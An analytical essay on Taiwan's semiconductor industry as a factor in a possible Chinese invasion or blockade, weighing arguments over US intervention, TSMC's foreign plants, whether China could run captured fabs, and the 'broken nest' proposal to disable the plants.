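An invasion would probably stop production even if other countries came to Taiwan's aid. Many military targets on the island are close to its industrial centres, so even precise strikes could damage the plants, according to Bloomberg Economics. China would probably also attack power supplies and undersea cables, and engineers might stay at home. Bloomberg expects Taiwan's defences to collapse quickly without American help and to hold out much longer with it. American help could therefore save Taiwan's government but expose the plants to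 months more fighting.

The equipment could break even if no missile hit it. A US congressional commission found in 2021 that an uncontrolled shutdown would damage machines that take months or years to repair or replace. Suppliers would be willing to help rebuild the plants if American forces defeated the invasion, but they might refuse under Chinese occupation. That is a long-term reason to fight for the plants, but victory would not relieve the immediate chip shortage.

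The case for intervention is stronger in a blockade because the plants might still be intact, but help would have to come quickly. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025) notes that Taiwan imports about 98% of its energy, gets almost half of its electricity from liquefied natural gas, and can store only a few weeks' supply of that gas. Bloomberg expects exports to recover once ships can get through again, though idled plants might need months to restart.

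Escorting merchant ships would be the obvious way to help, and it might not lead to a full-scale war. Rhodium Group's *If China Attacks Taiwan*, written with the German Marshall Fund, includes a scenario in which American warships escort commercial vessels through a Chinese quarantine and both sides back down after several weeks. Rhodium and its partners chose that peaceful ending to study the costs to China, so it is not evidence that Beijing would back down. But the scenario does show how a government could act to restore chip supplies without first deciding to fight a major war.

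If the escorts failed and war followed, the United States would be worse off economically than under a blockade, at least at first. Bloomberg estimates that US output would fall by 3.2% in a year-long blockade and by 6.6% in a war. Much of the $10.6 trillion loss would come from the war itself, so that figure is a poor measure of what other countries would save by fighting for Taiwan.

### The case against fighting for chips

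*Semiconductors Are Not a Reason to Defend Taiwan* (McCallion, 2022) argues against intervention mainly on the grounds that a war would cost far more than a chip shortage. McCallion wrote the paper for Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint. It cites an earlier RAND estimate that a year of severe war would reduce American output by 5% to 10% and Chinese output by 25% to 35%, not counting deaths or the risk of nuclear escalation.

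One answer is that threatening to fight can be worthwhile even if fighting would be a mistake. If China believes the threat and doesn't invade, the United States keeps its supply of chips and avoids a war. But Chinese leaders can make the same comparison, and if fighting for chips would clearly leave Americans worse off, they have reason to doubt the threat.

McCallion also argues that China cares more about Taiwan than the United States does and would accept greater losses. Sending much stronger American forces to the region might even make war more likely, because Beijing could decide to attack before they arrived. McCallion would rather reassure China and use the time to build chip plants in the United States and allied countries. Those plants would make losing Taiwan's chips less damaging, but McCallion is also assuming that Beijing is in no hurry. McCallion thinks China would probably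 invade only as a last resort, if Taiwan moved towards independence or peaceful unification became impossible.

Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, applies a similar argument to TSMC's American plants. Goldstein accepts that making chips at home in theory makes the United States less dependent on foreign suppliers in a crisis, but fears that TSMC's investment may come to look like a "large bribe" that draws the country into defending Taiwan. Goldstein argues that protecting plants in Taiwan can't justify a war with a nuclear-armed China that cares intensely about the outcome.

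The usual reply is that chips are only one of several American interests in Taiwan. Bloomberg Economics lists others. Taiwan is part of the First Island Chain, a line of territory from Japan to the Philippines that limits how far China's military can reach. Allies such as South Korea and Australia would doubt American promises to them if the United States failed to defend Taiwan. Taiwan is also a democracy, and more than a fifth of the world's seaborne trade passed through the Taiwan Strait in 2022.

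These interests only partly answer Goldstein's and McCallion's objections. They make *V* larger, so they could justify a war that chips alone could not. But they also make chips less important to the decision. The United States sent an aircraft carrier during the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1996, long before it relied on TSMC for its most advanced processors. If it would defend Taiwan for the same reasons today, the silicon shield adds little. Chips could change the decision only if an American president thought the other reasons were nearly enough to justify war.

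### What Beijing expects

McCallion points out that over the past quarter-century China has built up weapons meant to keep American forces at a distance, which suggests that its planners already think American intervention likely. Bloomberg Economics judges that China's government still considers an all-out attack too risky, partly because American forces might defeat it. The prospect of intervention therefore probably restrains China, but there is no good evidence that China expects intervention because of chips.

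Expecting other countries to intervene may make China less likely to attack Taiwan, but it can also make a war bigger. According to Bloomberg, China would probably open an invasion with missile strikes on Taiwan and might hit nearby American bases to keep the United States out of the war. Strikes on bases in Japan could bring Japan into the war regardless of its need for chips.

Recent American statements have given Beijing some reason to expect less American help for Taiwan. Donald Trump said during the 2024 campaign that Taiwan should "pay insurance" for its defence, though as president he has gone back to avoiding explicit commitments. According to Strategic Analysis Australia's *What a Taiwan war would mean*, Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, once promised to "fight and win" if deterrence failed. A year later he did not mention Taiwan in his speech, and when asked about a proposed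 $14 billion arms sale to the island, he said the decision was the president's.

Taiwan's government has appealed to America's interest in chips, which might matter more to an administration that cares less about alliances. In September 2026, Taiwan presented itself at a trade show as a democratic and reliable supplier willing to share the benefits of its chip industry, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan flexes chip diplomacy muscles as it faces pressure* (2026). In November, Foreign Minister Lin Chia-lung called Taiwan an "indispensable" partner in America's competition with China over AI. The State Department replied that trade and investment ties were growing closer and welcomed TSMC's spending in the United States, according to China Money Network's *Taiwan Casts Itself as Essential U.S. Tech Partner in China AI Race* (2026). Washington clearly values the chips but is also trying hard to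 get more of them made in the United States.

### Do plants abroad weaken the shield?

TSMC's largest foreign project is in Arizona. The company had pledged $165 billion there by March 2025 and added $100 billion in July 2026, which would bring the number of leading-edge chip and packaging plants to 12, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). Stimson (2026), in *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment*, reported on December 4 that TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, had announced another $100 billion, for a potential total of $365 billion. The July total of $265 billion is better supported because both TSMC and the Commerce Department have given it.

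TSMC's Arizona site will take years to become a substitute for Taiwan. The first plant has made 4 nm chips since late 2024, and the second should begin making 3 nm chips in 2027, according to the City of Phoenix. When all the announced plants are finished, the site should have about 30% of TSMC's capacity at 2 nm and below. The four plants added in July will also use those processes, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC announces additional US$100 billion investment in Arizona* (2026).

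American officials have given much higher numbers. On December 4 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that when Trump took office, the United States made less than 2% of the cutting-edge chips Americans used, and that this share would rise to 40% and then 50%, according to China Money Network's *Trump Puts Lutnick onstage as China Chip Controversy Shadows TSMC Groundbreaking* (2026). These are shares of American consumption, so they could be higher than Arizona's share of TSMC's production. Trump said that the country would have half of the world's chipmaking capacity by the end of his term. Focus Taiwan reported in July that experts called this impossible.

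Taiwan's government has supported the expansion while promising to keep the best technology at home. In March 2025 Premier Cho Jung-tai said that TSMC's plan fitted the government's policy of strengthening industry in Taiwan while expanding abroad, although the government learned that the deal was final only from the official announcement, according to the Taipei Times (2025). Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026) reports that the Cabinet said it would work to keep that technology on the island after the pledge of July 2026 added to public concern. Under the "N-2" policy, TSMC's plants abroad should stay two generations behind its newest process. The policy remained in force after Taiwan's trade deal with the United States in January, according to Zuhair's *TSMC and Taiwan to Pour $500 Billion Into U.S. Chipmaking*. It allows TSMC to make 2 nm chips in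 Arizona only after Taiwan has moved to newer technology.

Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said in July 2026 that the United States was unlikely to match TSMC's capacity in Taiwan, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. unlikely to match TSMC's Taiwan production capacity* (2026). Raymond Greene, who heads the American Institute in Taiwan, the unofficial US embassy, also said Taiwan would remain the industry's anchor. He noted that Taiwan's chip output was projected to reach NT$8.4 trillion in 2026, up from about NT$4.3 trillion in 2023. Taiwan's industry can therefore keep growing while its share of advanced chips declines. Both governments have reasons to calm Taiwanese fears about losing the industry, but the capacity figures support the two officials' claims for at least the next few years.

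TSMC's plants in Japan and Germany matter less for leading-edge chips, because the company designed its first Kumamoto plant and its Dresden plant for older processes, mainly to supply carmakers and industrial companies. Such plants can still reduce a particular industry's losses. Bloomberg Economics estimates that a cut-off from Taiwan would put up to 1.9 million BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Volkswagen vehicles at risk in 2026, but only about 1 million in 2030, as more advanced production starts in the United States and Europe.

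If Taiwan's partners would defend it mainly to keep their supply of chips, each new plant abroad gives them less reason to fight. Plants in Arizona could also supply the most politically influential buyers first. With enough packaging plants, the United States could secure its supply of AI processors long before it could replace Taiwan's chips for phones and computers. Losing Taiwan's plants would still hurt the rest of the economy, but Washington might face less pressure to act.

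If partners have other strong reasons to defend Taiwan, new plants could make it easier for them to do so. Martin and colleagues recommend moving some production abroad for this reason. They argue that the United States and its allies would be more willing to support Taiwan if a war were less likely to leave them without chips, because China could put less pressure on them by interrupting the supply. This is the case in which *g* is greater than *f* and a smaller *L* makes fighting easier. RAND did not test this argument by rerunning the exercise with more American plants.

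Supporters of the expansion also argue that it ties the two countries together. Arizona's governor, Katie Hobbs, said TSMC's project would "strengthen bilateral ties", according to Fortune (2025). Goldstein expects much the same effect but considers it a danger. The argument for closer ties has some merit while the American plants still rely on Taiwan for research, experienced engineers and packaging, because a war would damage the investment in Arizona as well as the plants in Taiwan. But the City of Phoenix expects the finished site to be an independent manufacturing cluster, and the more independent it becomes, the less its owners and customers would lose if Taiwan's plants stopped.

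The slow construction of the Arizona plants may encourage Beijing to wait. If China's leaders think chips make American intervention more likely, they can expect that effect to weaken as the plants open. McCallion similarly argues that if fear of losing chips deterred Beijing, it would probably wait until China could make enough of its own. Such a delay would be worth having, but it would last only as long as Beijing thought waiting improved its position.

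## What China would gain by capturing the plants

McKinney and Harris proposed the broken nest strategy to deny an invader a prize. The plants are a prize only if Beijing wants them in working order and can expect to run them. Some Chinese writers have described TSMC as worth having, but China's government gives other reasons for wanting Taiwan, and foreign companies supply much of what the plants need.

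### Chinese writers on TSMC as a prize

The best-known Chinese call to take TSMC came from Chen Wenling, chief economist of the China Center for International Economic Exchanges, in a speech on May 30, 2022. Chen said that if the West imposed sanctions on China as destructive as those on Russia, China would have to recover Taiwan and "must seize TSMC" as it rebuilt its supply chains, according to The Japan Times (2022). China's top economic planning agency oversees Chen's research group, so this was more than a private opinion, but the agency does not decide whether China goes to war.

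McKinney cites Chen's call but leaves out its condition, which was that China had lost access to foreign technology. The extracts in Chinascope's *China's Government Scholar* support this conditional reading, since Chen wanted countermeasures that would slow other countries' efforts to cut China out of supply chains. The speech is evidence that a harsh cut-off could make TSMC a more tempting target, but weaker evidence that anyone in Beijing wanted to seize it under the conditions of 2022.

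McKinney's other example is even weaker. The columnist Chen Feng wrote in December 2022 that Taiwan's chip industry could help China escape the "middle-income trap", the slowdown that keeps many developing countries from becoming rich. Chen Feng evidently saw the industry as a benefit of unification, but the essay's title, roughly "The dawn of peaceful unification with Taiwan is quietly rising", doesn't suggest a plan to take the industry by force.

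### What Chinese officials say

Chinese officials explain the claim to Taiwan in terms of history and nationhood. On October 14, 2026, Chen Binhua, a spokesperson for China's Taiwan Affairs Office, called unification a historic task of the Communist Party and a requirement of national rejuvenation, as Shang and Zhang (2026) reported for the state news agency Xinhua in *Taiwan Affairs Office: Uniting with Taiwan Compatriots to Create a Better Future*. A year earlier, Wang Huning, one of the party's most senior leaders, listed seven things he said would improve in Taiwan after peaceful unification. Chips were not among the seven, which Taiwan Security Monitor gave as the economy, energy and resources, infrastructure, security, external exchanges, living standards and cultural life.

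But Wang was trying to make unification attractive to people in Taiwan, and was unlikely to tell them that Beijing wanted their most valuable company. In April 2026 Chen Binhua came a little closer to the subject, saying that Taiwan's economy would gain "new vitality" from China's huge market and the island's strengths, according to Reuters.

When officials talk about TSMC, they are usually attacking Taiwan's governing Democratic Progressive Party. Asked on December 2, 2026, about a reported TSMC plan to invest $22.6 billion in Texas, Zhu Fenglian, another spokesperson for the office, said that moving advanced production abroad was a step towards hollowing out Taiwan's chip industry (Huang and Zhang 2026, *Taiwan Affairs Office: DPP Authorities Sacrifice Taiwan's Industrial Interests*). A government that hoped to control the plants would want them to stay in Taiwan. But many people in Taiwan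 worry about losing the industry, so Zhu had a good reason to say this even if Beijing had no interest in the plants.

Beijing's hostility to the broken nest proposal is just as hard to interpret. The Taiwan Affairs Office published a full-page rebuttal in December 2021, soon after the proposal appeared, according to McKinney. In January 2025 the office answered similar remarks by Elbridge Colby, then a nominee for a senior Pentagon post, by warning Taiwan that relying on the United States would only bring it harm, according to Global Times' *TSMC 'a piece of meat on the chopping block'*. Chinese leaders would want to discredit a plan to destroy the plants whether they valued the plants or cared only about turning Taiwanese opinion against the United States.

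Beijing also plays down its need for foreign technology. In November 2026 Zhu was asked about possible new Taiwanese controls on chip exports and said that attempts to blockade the mainland's development would never stop it, according to Xinhua's *Mainland slams Taiwan's DPP authorities for sacrificing island's interests to follow U.S.* (2026). The article also reports that China's AI computing capacity had grown by 146% in a year. That figure measures installed capacity, so it doesn't show how much uses chips made in China.

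Public statements like these are poor evidence of what China's leaders would do. Spokespeople repeat an approved position, economists can be bolder because their words don't commit the government, and leaders who did plan to seize the plants would have no reason to announce it. In *Annexation of Taiwan* (2024), a study for Rice University's Baker Institute, Gabriel Collins and Andrew Erickson write that Xi Jinping's main aim would be to gain political control of the island along with much of its industry and technology intact. They infer this from China's behaviour and interests, using only public sources. They also give reasons for wanting Taiwan that are unrelated to chips, including its military position and its democracy.

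Donald Trump went further in July 2024, telling Bloomberg that the chip plants were the "apple of President Xi's eye". Even McKinney thinks this may be an overstatement. Some well-placed people in China do seem to see the plants as a benefit of taking Taiwan, but there is little sign that Beijing would start a war to get them. The prospect of gaining the plants could still influence a close decision, provided they would work after capture.

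### What a captured plant needs

Collins and Erickson list six ways in which a Chinese attempt to control TSMC could fail. Three are legal and financial obstacles to a forced purchase of the company's shares, such as giving Taiwan's government a veto over any sale. These would matter in a takeover without an invasion but would do little to stop an occupying army. A fourth is American military intervention. The remaining two, an embargo by foreign suppliers and resistance by TSMC's workers, would threaten production even after a complete Chinese victory.

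The plants could not run without their engineers, who know how to keep hundreds of process steps within tolerance. Collins and Erickson suggest that workers could refuse to serve a company under Beijing's control, sabotage equipment or leave with the help of allied forces. They think "quiet quitting" could do great damage even without open resistance, because TSMC's output depends on people willing to make an extra effort. They also expect executives to be wary after seeing China's government turn on prominent business figures such as Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba.

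The occupation authorities could use high salaries or threats to get engineers to work, since most would have families on the island and need an income. But threats work less well when a supervisor cannot easily judge the work. If an engineer cannot explain why a few more chips on each wafer are failing, the supervisor may be unable to tell whether the engineer made too little effort or the problem was hard. An occupier might therefore get the plants running but with many more defects.

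The machines would be harder to keep running. ASML's EUV machines produce light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin, which gradually dirties the mirror that collects the light. They need regular maintenance and replacement parts, many of which nobody else makes. With around a hundred or more of these machines, an occupier could strip some to repair others, but that would only delay the shortage of parts, and it wouldn't help if the same part wore out in all of them. The plants also contain many American machines for depositing and etching films.

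The chemicals come largely from Japan. Photoresist, the light-sensitive coating, has to match the machine and process, so a Chinese substitute would need long testing even if its ingredients were similar. Collins and Erickson also name Shin-Etsu, a Japanese supplier of silicon wafers, among the companies that could be expected to side with Washington rather than keep selling to China.

Design software comes mainly from American companies, and Pham and Scholten say important design rights are also held in South Korea and Europe. Chinese engineers could keep using installed copies of the software for a time, but it has to be updated as TSMC's processes change.

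TSMC would also lose most of its customers' new designs, because companies such as Nvidia and Apple would be unlikely to send them to a plant under Chinese occupation. This would matter less to Beijing than to TSMC's shareholders, because Huawei and other Chinese companies design their own processors and would want to use the capacity. They would first have to adapt designs made for SMIC's processes to TSMC's.

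China controls some inputs itself, including rare earths, which go into magnets and other components of advanced machinery. It restricts their export. In October 2026 its government denied reports that TSMC had asked suppliers to look for alternatives to rare earths from the mainland, according to Global Times' *Chinese mainland spokesperson slams reports of TSMC asking suppliers to assess alternatives* (2026). Control over rare earths would not let China run a plant alone, but it would give Beijing leverage if foreign suppliers imposed an embargo.

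### Whether an embargo would hold

In October 2022 Taiwan's security chief argued that TSMC's plants did not need to be destroyed because China could not use them without parts from ASML. Evertiq reported that Taiwan's National Security Bureau had said destruction might not be necessary. David Sacks of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, reached a similar conclusion in May 2023 and called the threat to destroy the plants unnecessary and counterproductive. If they are right, China would gain almost nothing by capturing the plants, even if they were left intact.

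Their argument depends on suppliers refusing to serve the plants for years. Collins and Erickson doubt that this would happen if China gained control of TSMC without a war, because the rest of the world would still need the chips and would lose them by refusing to supply the plants. They call such a refusal an "economic murder-suicide pact" that American allies, and powerful interests within the United States, might be unwilling to accept. Much as Collins and Erickson predict, the industry players in RAND's exercise wanted to keep buying from the plants after Taiwan had agreed to unify.

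An embargo would be more likely to hold after an invasion. The public in supplier countries would be angry, American soldiers might have died, and the plants might be too badly damaged to offer buyers anything soon. But the pressure to lift the embargo could grow as the shortage continued, especially if Beijing offered chips to countries that resumed supplies. China would also need only a few defectors. The Dutch government could stop new EUV machines from reaching Taiwan if it kept to the embargo, but spare parts and chemicals are much easier to smuggle.

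If suppliers kept working with the plants, Beijing could reserve the most powerful chips for companies such as Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, as Collins and Erickson point out. It could sell the rest only to buyers who accepted its rule over Taiwan or shared their technology. It would also acquire factories that would take many years to build. By their count, SMIC invested about $27 billion between 2012 and 2024, while TSMC invested roughly six times as much.

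TSMC's staff could be as valuable to China as its buildings. Collins and Erickson compare the staff to the more than 1,600 German rocket specialists whom the United States brought over after the Second World War. The US Army estimated that the Germans' experience advanced American rocket programmes by ten years. The comparison is weaker if TSMC's engineers don't cooperate. Many of the Germans were leaving a ruined country for a better life, while TSMC's engineers would be working for the army that had just invaded Taiwan.

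### Could Chinese engineers find substitutes?

McKinney objects to the "useless without suppliers" argument for a different reason. Even if the embargo held, McKinney argues, Chinese engineers would "with time" probably find a good enough solution, as they had with deep ultraviolet lithography. An embargo therefore can't guarantee that the plants would stay useless in the long run, whereas destroying them could. McKinney adds that telling Beijing the plants would be safe in an invasion is almost an invitation to take them.

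The example of deep ultraviolet lithography was only partly relevant when McKinney wrote in 2024. SMIC had surprised foreign analysts by making 7 nm chips without EUV, but it mainly used machines bought from ASML. Its success did not show that SMIC could keep such machines running for years without ASML's help.

China has since produced better evidence for McKinney's view. In July 2026 it began making its own immersion deep ultraviolet machines, according to Li's *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (2026). Immersion machines put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to print finer features. A state-backed company in Shanghai was due to deliver the first units to SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT by the end of the year. The Chinese machines print features for 28 nm chips in a single exposure and can reach 7 nm with repeated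 exposures, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), citing The Information. ASML's shares fell by more than 7% in a day.

ChinaTechNews.com contrasts the news with a forecast published in June by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which did not expect China to make such machines on a commercial scale until the mid-2030s. The first machines arrived sooner than many people expected, but the forecast was about commercial-scale production and could still prove right. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, puts China's output at five lithography machines a year, against 130 for ASML.

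Chinese companies are further ahead in the machines that deposit and etch films. James reports that they now outsell the American company KLA in these categories. This is weak evidence of their strength, since KLA is best known for inspection equipment, but China does have an established industry that could supply replacements for some of the American machines in a captured plant. Engineers would still have to adjust the manufacturing process around each replacement, and a small change in one step can spoil the results of later ones.

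The EUV machines would be the hardest to replace or repair. According to Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a prototype EUV light source with an output of 15 watts in October 2026. Commercial machines use sources of several hundred watts, because a dim source takes too long to expose each wafer. The company said that 90% of the prototype came from China, but mass production was still three to five years away, and both the power and the long-term stability needed a lot of work. The machine also needs extremely precise mirrors and a stage that moves the wafer with almost no error.

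China has also built a prototype of an entire EUV machine, but according to James, the prototype had not made any chips by August 2026. Jo (2026) reached a similar judgement in October in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*. The timetable for the light source also fits the date that Pham and Scholten cite, which is 2030 at the earliest.

McKinney is probably right that an embargo would not keep the plants useless forever. Maintaining captured EUV machines takes many of the same skills as building new ones, and China is clearly acquiring those skills. Captured machines would also give its engineers working examples to study. But nothing China had shown by late 2026 suggests that it could keep TSMC's EUV machines running near their normal output soon after an invasion.

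### How long a head start would capture give?

As China's engineers get better at building advanced chipmaking machines, they could get captured plants running sooner, but China could also do without the plants sooner. It would benefit from capturing them only during the period between those two points.

Let *D* be the number of years China would need to reach the level of Taiwan's plants on its own. Let *R* be the number of years it would need to restart captured plants under an embargo, and *S* the number it would need if foreign suppliers helped. If *e* is the chance that the embargo holds, and *R* and *S* are both smaller than *D*, the expected head start from capture is

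*e*(*D* − *R*) + (1 − *e*)(*D* − *S*).

Suppose, for illustration, that China would need eight years to match the plants on its own (*D*), five to restart them under an embargo (*R*) and one to restart them with suppliers' help, and that the embargo has a 70% chance of holding (*e*). Capture would then give China an expected head start of 4.2 years (0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 7). If better Chinese technology reduced *D* to four years and *R* to three, the head start would fall to 1.6 years. Sacks and Taiwan's security chief are right if an embargo is nearly certain to hold and China could not restart the plants much before it could match them at home. McKinney objects that *R* might be short enough to matter, while Collins and Erickson give reasons to doubt that *e* is close to one.

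The formula treats a plant as either running or idle, which understates how useful a partial recovery could be to a government interested mainly in AI. Epoch AI estimates that the four main American designers of AI chips used only about 12% of the world's advanced logic dies in 2025, and that Taiwan made roughly four fifths of the world total. If China kept a tenth of Taiwan's advanced capacity running, it would have dies equal to about 8% of that year's world output, or two thirds of what the four companies used.

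China would still have to package those dies with fast memory. TSMC's packaging plants don't need EUV machines, so they might be easier to restart than its most advanced fabs. But the South Korean and American memory makers could join the embargo. China might also capture Micron's memory plants in Taiwan, but they would have many of the same problems with parts and engineers.

Older plants would be the easiest to run, since Chinese engineers already operate similar equipment at home. Evertiq says the plants of UMC, Taiwan's second-largest contract chipmaker, would also add to China's manufacturing power. China could restart older plants most quickly, but it needs them least because it already has a surplus of mature chips.

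## The broken nest proposal and ways to disable the plants

China has some reason to capture Taiwan's plants intact if it has any chance of running them. Taiwan could remove that reason by making sure an invader found nothing usable. *Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris, 2021) made this the centre of a larger plan to deter an invasion without the threat of war with the United States. The title comes from a Chinese proverb that asks how any eggs can stay whole beneath a broken nest.

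McKinney later wrote that the idea came from the silicon shield and from *The Dark Forest*, a novel by the Chinese writer Liu Cixin in which humanity faces an alien invasion. Humanity defends itself by threatening to reveal the positions of both Earth and the aliens' home world to the rest of the universe, which would get both destroyed. Taiwan would likewise threaten an act that would hurt both itself and the invader.

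### From denial to punishment

The argument starts with the military balance. In 1950 the US Navy could keep China's army off Taiwan by sailing into the strait, and in the 1990s President Clinton could still deter China with two aircraft carrier groups. China then spent heavily on missiles that could hit such ships. By 2021 McKinney and Harris thought that China could probably conquer the island even if the United States intervened. A Chinese analyst with contacts in the navy told them that China aimed to complete an invasion within 14 hours and expected American and Japanese forces to need 24 hours to respond. The 14-hour figure is hard to believe for an island of 23 million people, and it comes from one unnamed source. But the argument only requires that China's leaders think they might win before help arrives.

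McKinney and Harris also think the American threat to fight is losing credibility. A war with China would be ruinous for the United States even if it won, and victory would leave it guarding Taiwan indefinitely. Beijing may conclude that the United States would stay out, or would fight and lose, and either conclusion could make an invasion look rational. They think sending more American ships and aircraft would not solve the problem because China would build more too, leading to an arms race that the United States would struggle to win and that would make a diplomatic settlement less likely.

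They conclude that deterrence should rest on punishments that don't require the United States to fight. The American military's AirSea Battle concept of 2010 already included a form of punishment, extensive strikes on the Chinese mainland, but China has good reason to doubt that a president would order such strikes on a nuclear power. China could face sanctions, a ruined chip industry and a hostile population in Taiwan without that order. In a later paper for Defense Priorities, Harris added that Taiwan and its neighbours should do most of the work of deterring China, because they have the most at stake.

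In a podcast named after McKinney and Harris's article *Broken Nest*, Cliff (2022) rejects the claim that China could already conquer Taiwan. Cliff, who studies China's military at the US Army War College, had concluded in 2015 that China could not take the island in the near term, and thinks the United States could keep it that way by concentrating on a few key capabilities. Cliff also describes a reply to the article by Eric Chan of the US Air Force, who points out that China had been building up its forces for 25 years while the United States was busy in Iraq and Afghanistan, so American restraint had not prevented an arms race. Bloomberg Economics more recently judged that Beijing still considers an all-out attack too risky, which is another sign that McKinney and Harris gave up on denial too early.

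McKinney and Harris (2024), in *Deterrence Gap*, changed this part of the argument. They expected the United States and its partners to recover much of their military advantage by the 2030s, partly through new bombers and submarines, which would give China a reason to attack before that happened. They put the chance of a major invasion within ten years towards the upper end of 51% to 80%, although only 10% of the specialists in a survey they cite thought an invasion likely. They now treated the threat to destroy the plants as a stopgap until Taiwan and the United States had stronger forces in place.

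### The whole package

McKinney and Harris say that none of the punishments they propose would be enough alone. Taiwan would start by making an invasion more damaging to China. It would buy mobile missile launchers and sea mines for use against a landing fleet, and prepare its people for civil disobedience and guerrilla war under occupation. It would also threaten to destroy TSMC's plants, perhaps with an automatic mechanism that would go off once someone had confirmed an invasion. The United States and its allies would promise refuge to Taiwan's chip engineers and plan their evacuation in advance.

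Two further measures would make the lost chips harder to replace. The United States would prepare a ban on all chip exports to China, with the support of South Korea, whose company Samsung was the only other source of the most advanced chips. Taiwan would publish plans for missile strikes on Chinese chip plants, including SMIC's in Shanghai. The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* objects that Taiwan would have to justify an attack on civilian factories under the law of armed conflict. Taiwan could more easily justify attacking a plant that supplied China's armed forces than one that made chips for washing machines.

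The other threats have little to do with chips. The United States would prepare wider economic sanctions and work with Japan and other allies to make China's surroundings less secure after an invasion. It might also signal that it would then let Japan, South Korea and Australia build nuclear weapons. McKinney and Harris want Beijing to see that if it took Taiwan, it would lose other things it wants, such as economic growth and secure borders. They aim to make the island "unwantable" again, recalling that Mao Zedong told Henry Kissinger in 1975 that he did not want Taiwan back yet because it was full of counter-revolutionaries.

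The plan also includes reassurance, because Beijing may attack regardless of the consequences if it thinks it is losing Taiwan for good. The United States would state clearly that Taiwan's status is undetermined and that it has no plans to support independence, while still opposing any use of force. It would reduce its forces near Taiwan only after the threat of punishment had become credible. Cliff and Chan reply that these assurances were already American policy, so repeating them would not make waiting any more attractive to Beijing.

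In 2024 McKinney and Harris made more specific proposals. The US president would promise not to station forces permanently in Taiwan, and the United States would stop answering each Chinese change to the status quo with one of its own. The promise would restate what Washington accepted when it established relations with Beijing, but the second proposal would change current practice.

Chinese public opinion may also have made it politically riskier for Beijing to delay unification. McKinney and Harris cite a 2019 telephone survey in nine large Chinese cities in which 53% of respondents supported armed unification, and an online survey in 2020 and 2021 that found 55%. A 2013 survey had found only 7%. The surveys reached people in different ways, so the real increase may be smaller, and American promises could reverse it only to a limited extent.

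### What destroying the plants would add

The threat to destroy the plants could deter China in two ways. China would gain nothing by capturing them, and it would lose access to Taiwan's chips for longer than it would from the fighting alone. In 2021 McKinney and Harris put more emphasis on the lost chips. They called TSMC China's most important supplier and noted that China made only 6% of the chips it used in 2020. (*Deterrence Gap* gives 16% for the same year, perhaps because it includes chips from foreign-owned plants in China.) They argued that without TSMC, China's high-tech industries would come to a halt in the middle of a war, and the damage would last for years afterward.

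This part of the threat works only while China still buys the chips it would lose. *Deterrence Gap* came out after the United States cut China off from the most advanced chips in October 2022, and McKinney and Harris no longer expected fear of losing its supply to deter China. They write in one place that the prospect of losing TSMC's products is "no longer a factor", and in another that it will not frighten Beijing "for much longer". The second statement is more accurate, because China still imports hundreds of billions of ordinary chips a year, many of them from Taiwan.

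McKinney and Harris now emphasised what China would gain by capturing the plants. They argued that the best way to remove this gain was to show that the plants would break if anyone tried to take them. Otherwise, they wrote, the silicon shield would become a "Silicon Magnet". They regretted that American policy had brought this about and would rather have kept China dependent on Taiwan's chips for as long as possible, because they considered deterring a war more important than winning a technological competition.

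The two effects depend largely on different plants. China would gain mostly from capturing the leading-edge plants, but most of the chips it still buys from Taiwan are ordinary ones. If Taiwan destroyed only the plants with EUV machines, China would have much less to capture, but its supply of controllers for cars and appliances might hardly fall. To cut that supply further, Taiwan would have to destroy its older plants too. China is already building replacements for those at home, so the proposed missile strikes on Chinese plants matter more than they did in 2021. But hitting one SMIC site would leave most of China's production intact.

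Neither effect matters much if a war would ruin the plants anyway. If Beijing thinks the plants have a 40% chance of surviving an invasion in usable condition, it expects to gain only 40% of what working plants would be worth. The threat to destroy them can reduce Beijing's expected gain by at most that amount.

Chan's main criticism is that a war would already devastate China's economy, so destroying the chip industry would add little to the harm. Cliff agrees, noting that China's exports to the United States and Japan alone were worth more than $600 billion a year, or nearly 5% of its GDP, and that a war would probably end that trade. By comparison, McKinney and Harris cite a Barclays estimate that the 2022 chip controls would cost China at least 0.6% of GDP a year in the short term. If access to advanced chips is worth roughly that much to China's economy, losing that access or capturing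 the plants would matter far less than losing two of China's biggest customers.

The comparison is less convincing for a government that thinks AI will decide which country is strongest, since it would value the plants far above their contribution to GDP. Cliff also thinks the symbolic value of unification makes it impossible to calculate how much loss Beijing would accept. If so, nobody can be sure that an additional loss would be too small to matter. Cliff concludes that anything that increases Beijing's losses from an attack helps to deter it, but relying on punishment alone would be foolish.

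### Four ways to put the plants out of use

Demolition is the best-known way to keep the plants from China, but others are less drastic. In a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, Yadav and Reason compare demolition with sabotage of selected machines, evacuation of key staff and international sanctions. Remote shut-off of the EUV machines entered the debate in 2024. The durations in the table are rough because no plant of this kind has gone through an invasion.

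| Method | Who would control it | Could anyone undo it? | How long production might stop | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demolition | Taiwan's government, with the companies' help | Only by rebuilding | Years | Troops reach the plants first, or leaders refuse to give the order |
| Remote shut-off of EUV machines | ASML, under pressure from the Dutch government | Yes, in principle | Until ASML restored the machines or China found a way round the block | Cut cables, jamming or cyberattacks |
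| Evacuation of key staff | Taiwan, the host countries and the engineers themselves | Yes, if the engineers return | Until others learned their work | A fast invasion, closed ports and airports, or engineers who stay |
| Withdrawal of supplier support | Supplier companies and their governments | Yes | As long as the embargo held | Defections, smuggling or Chinese substitutes |

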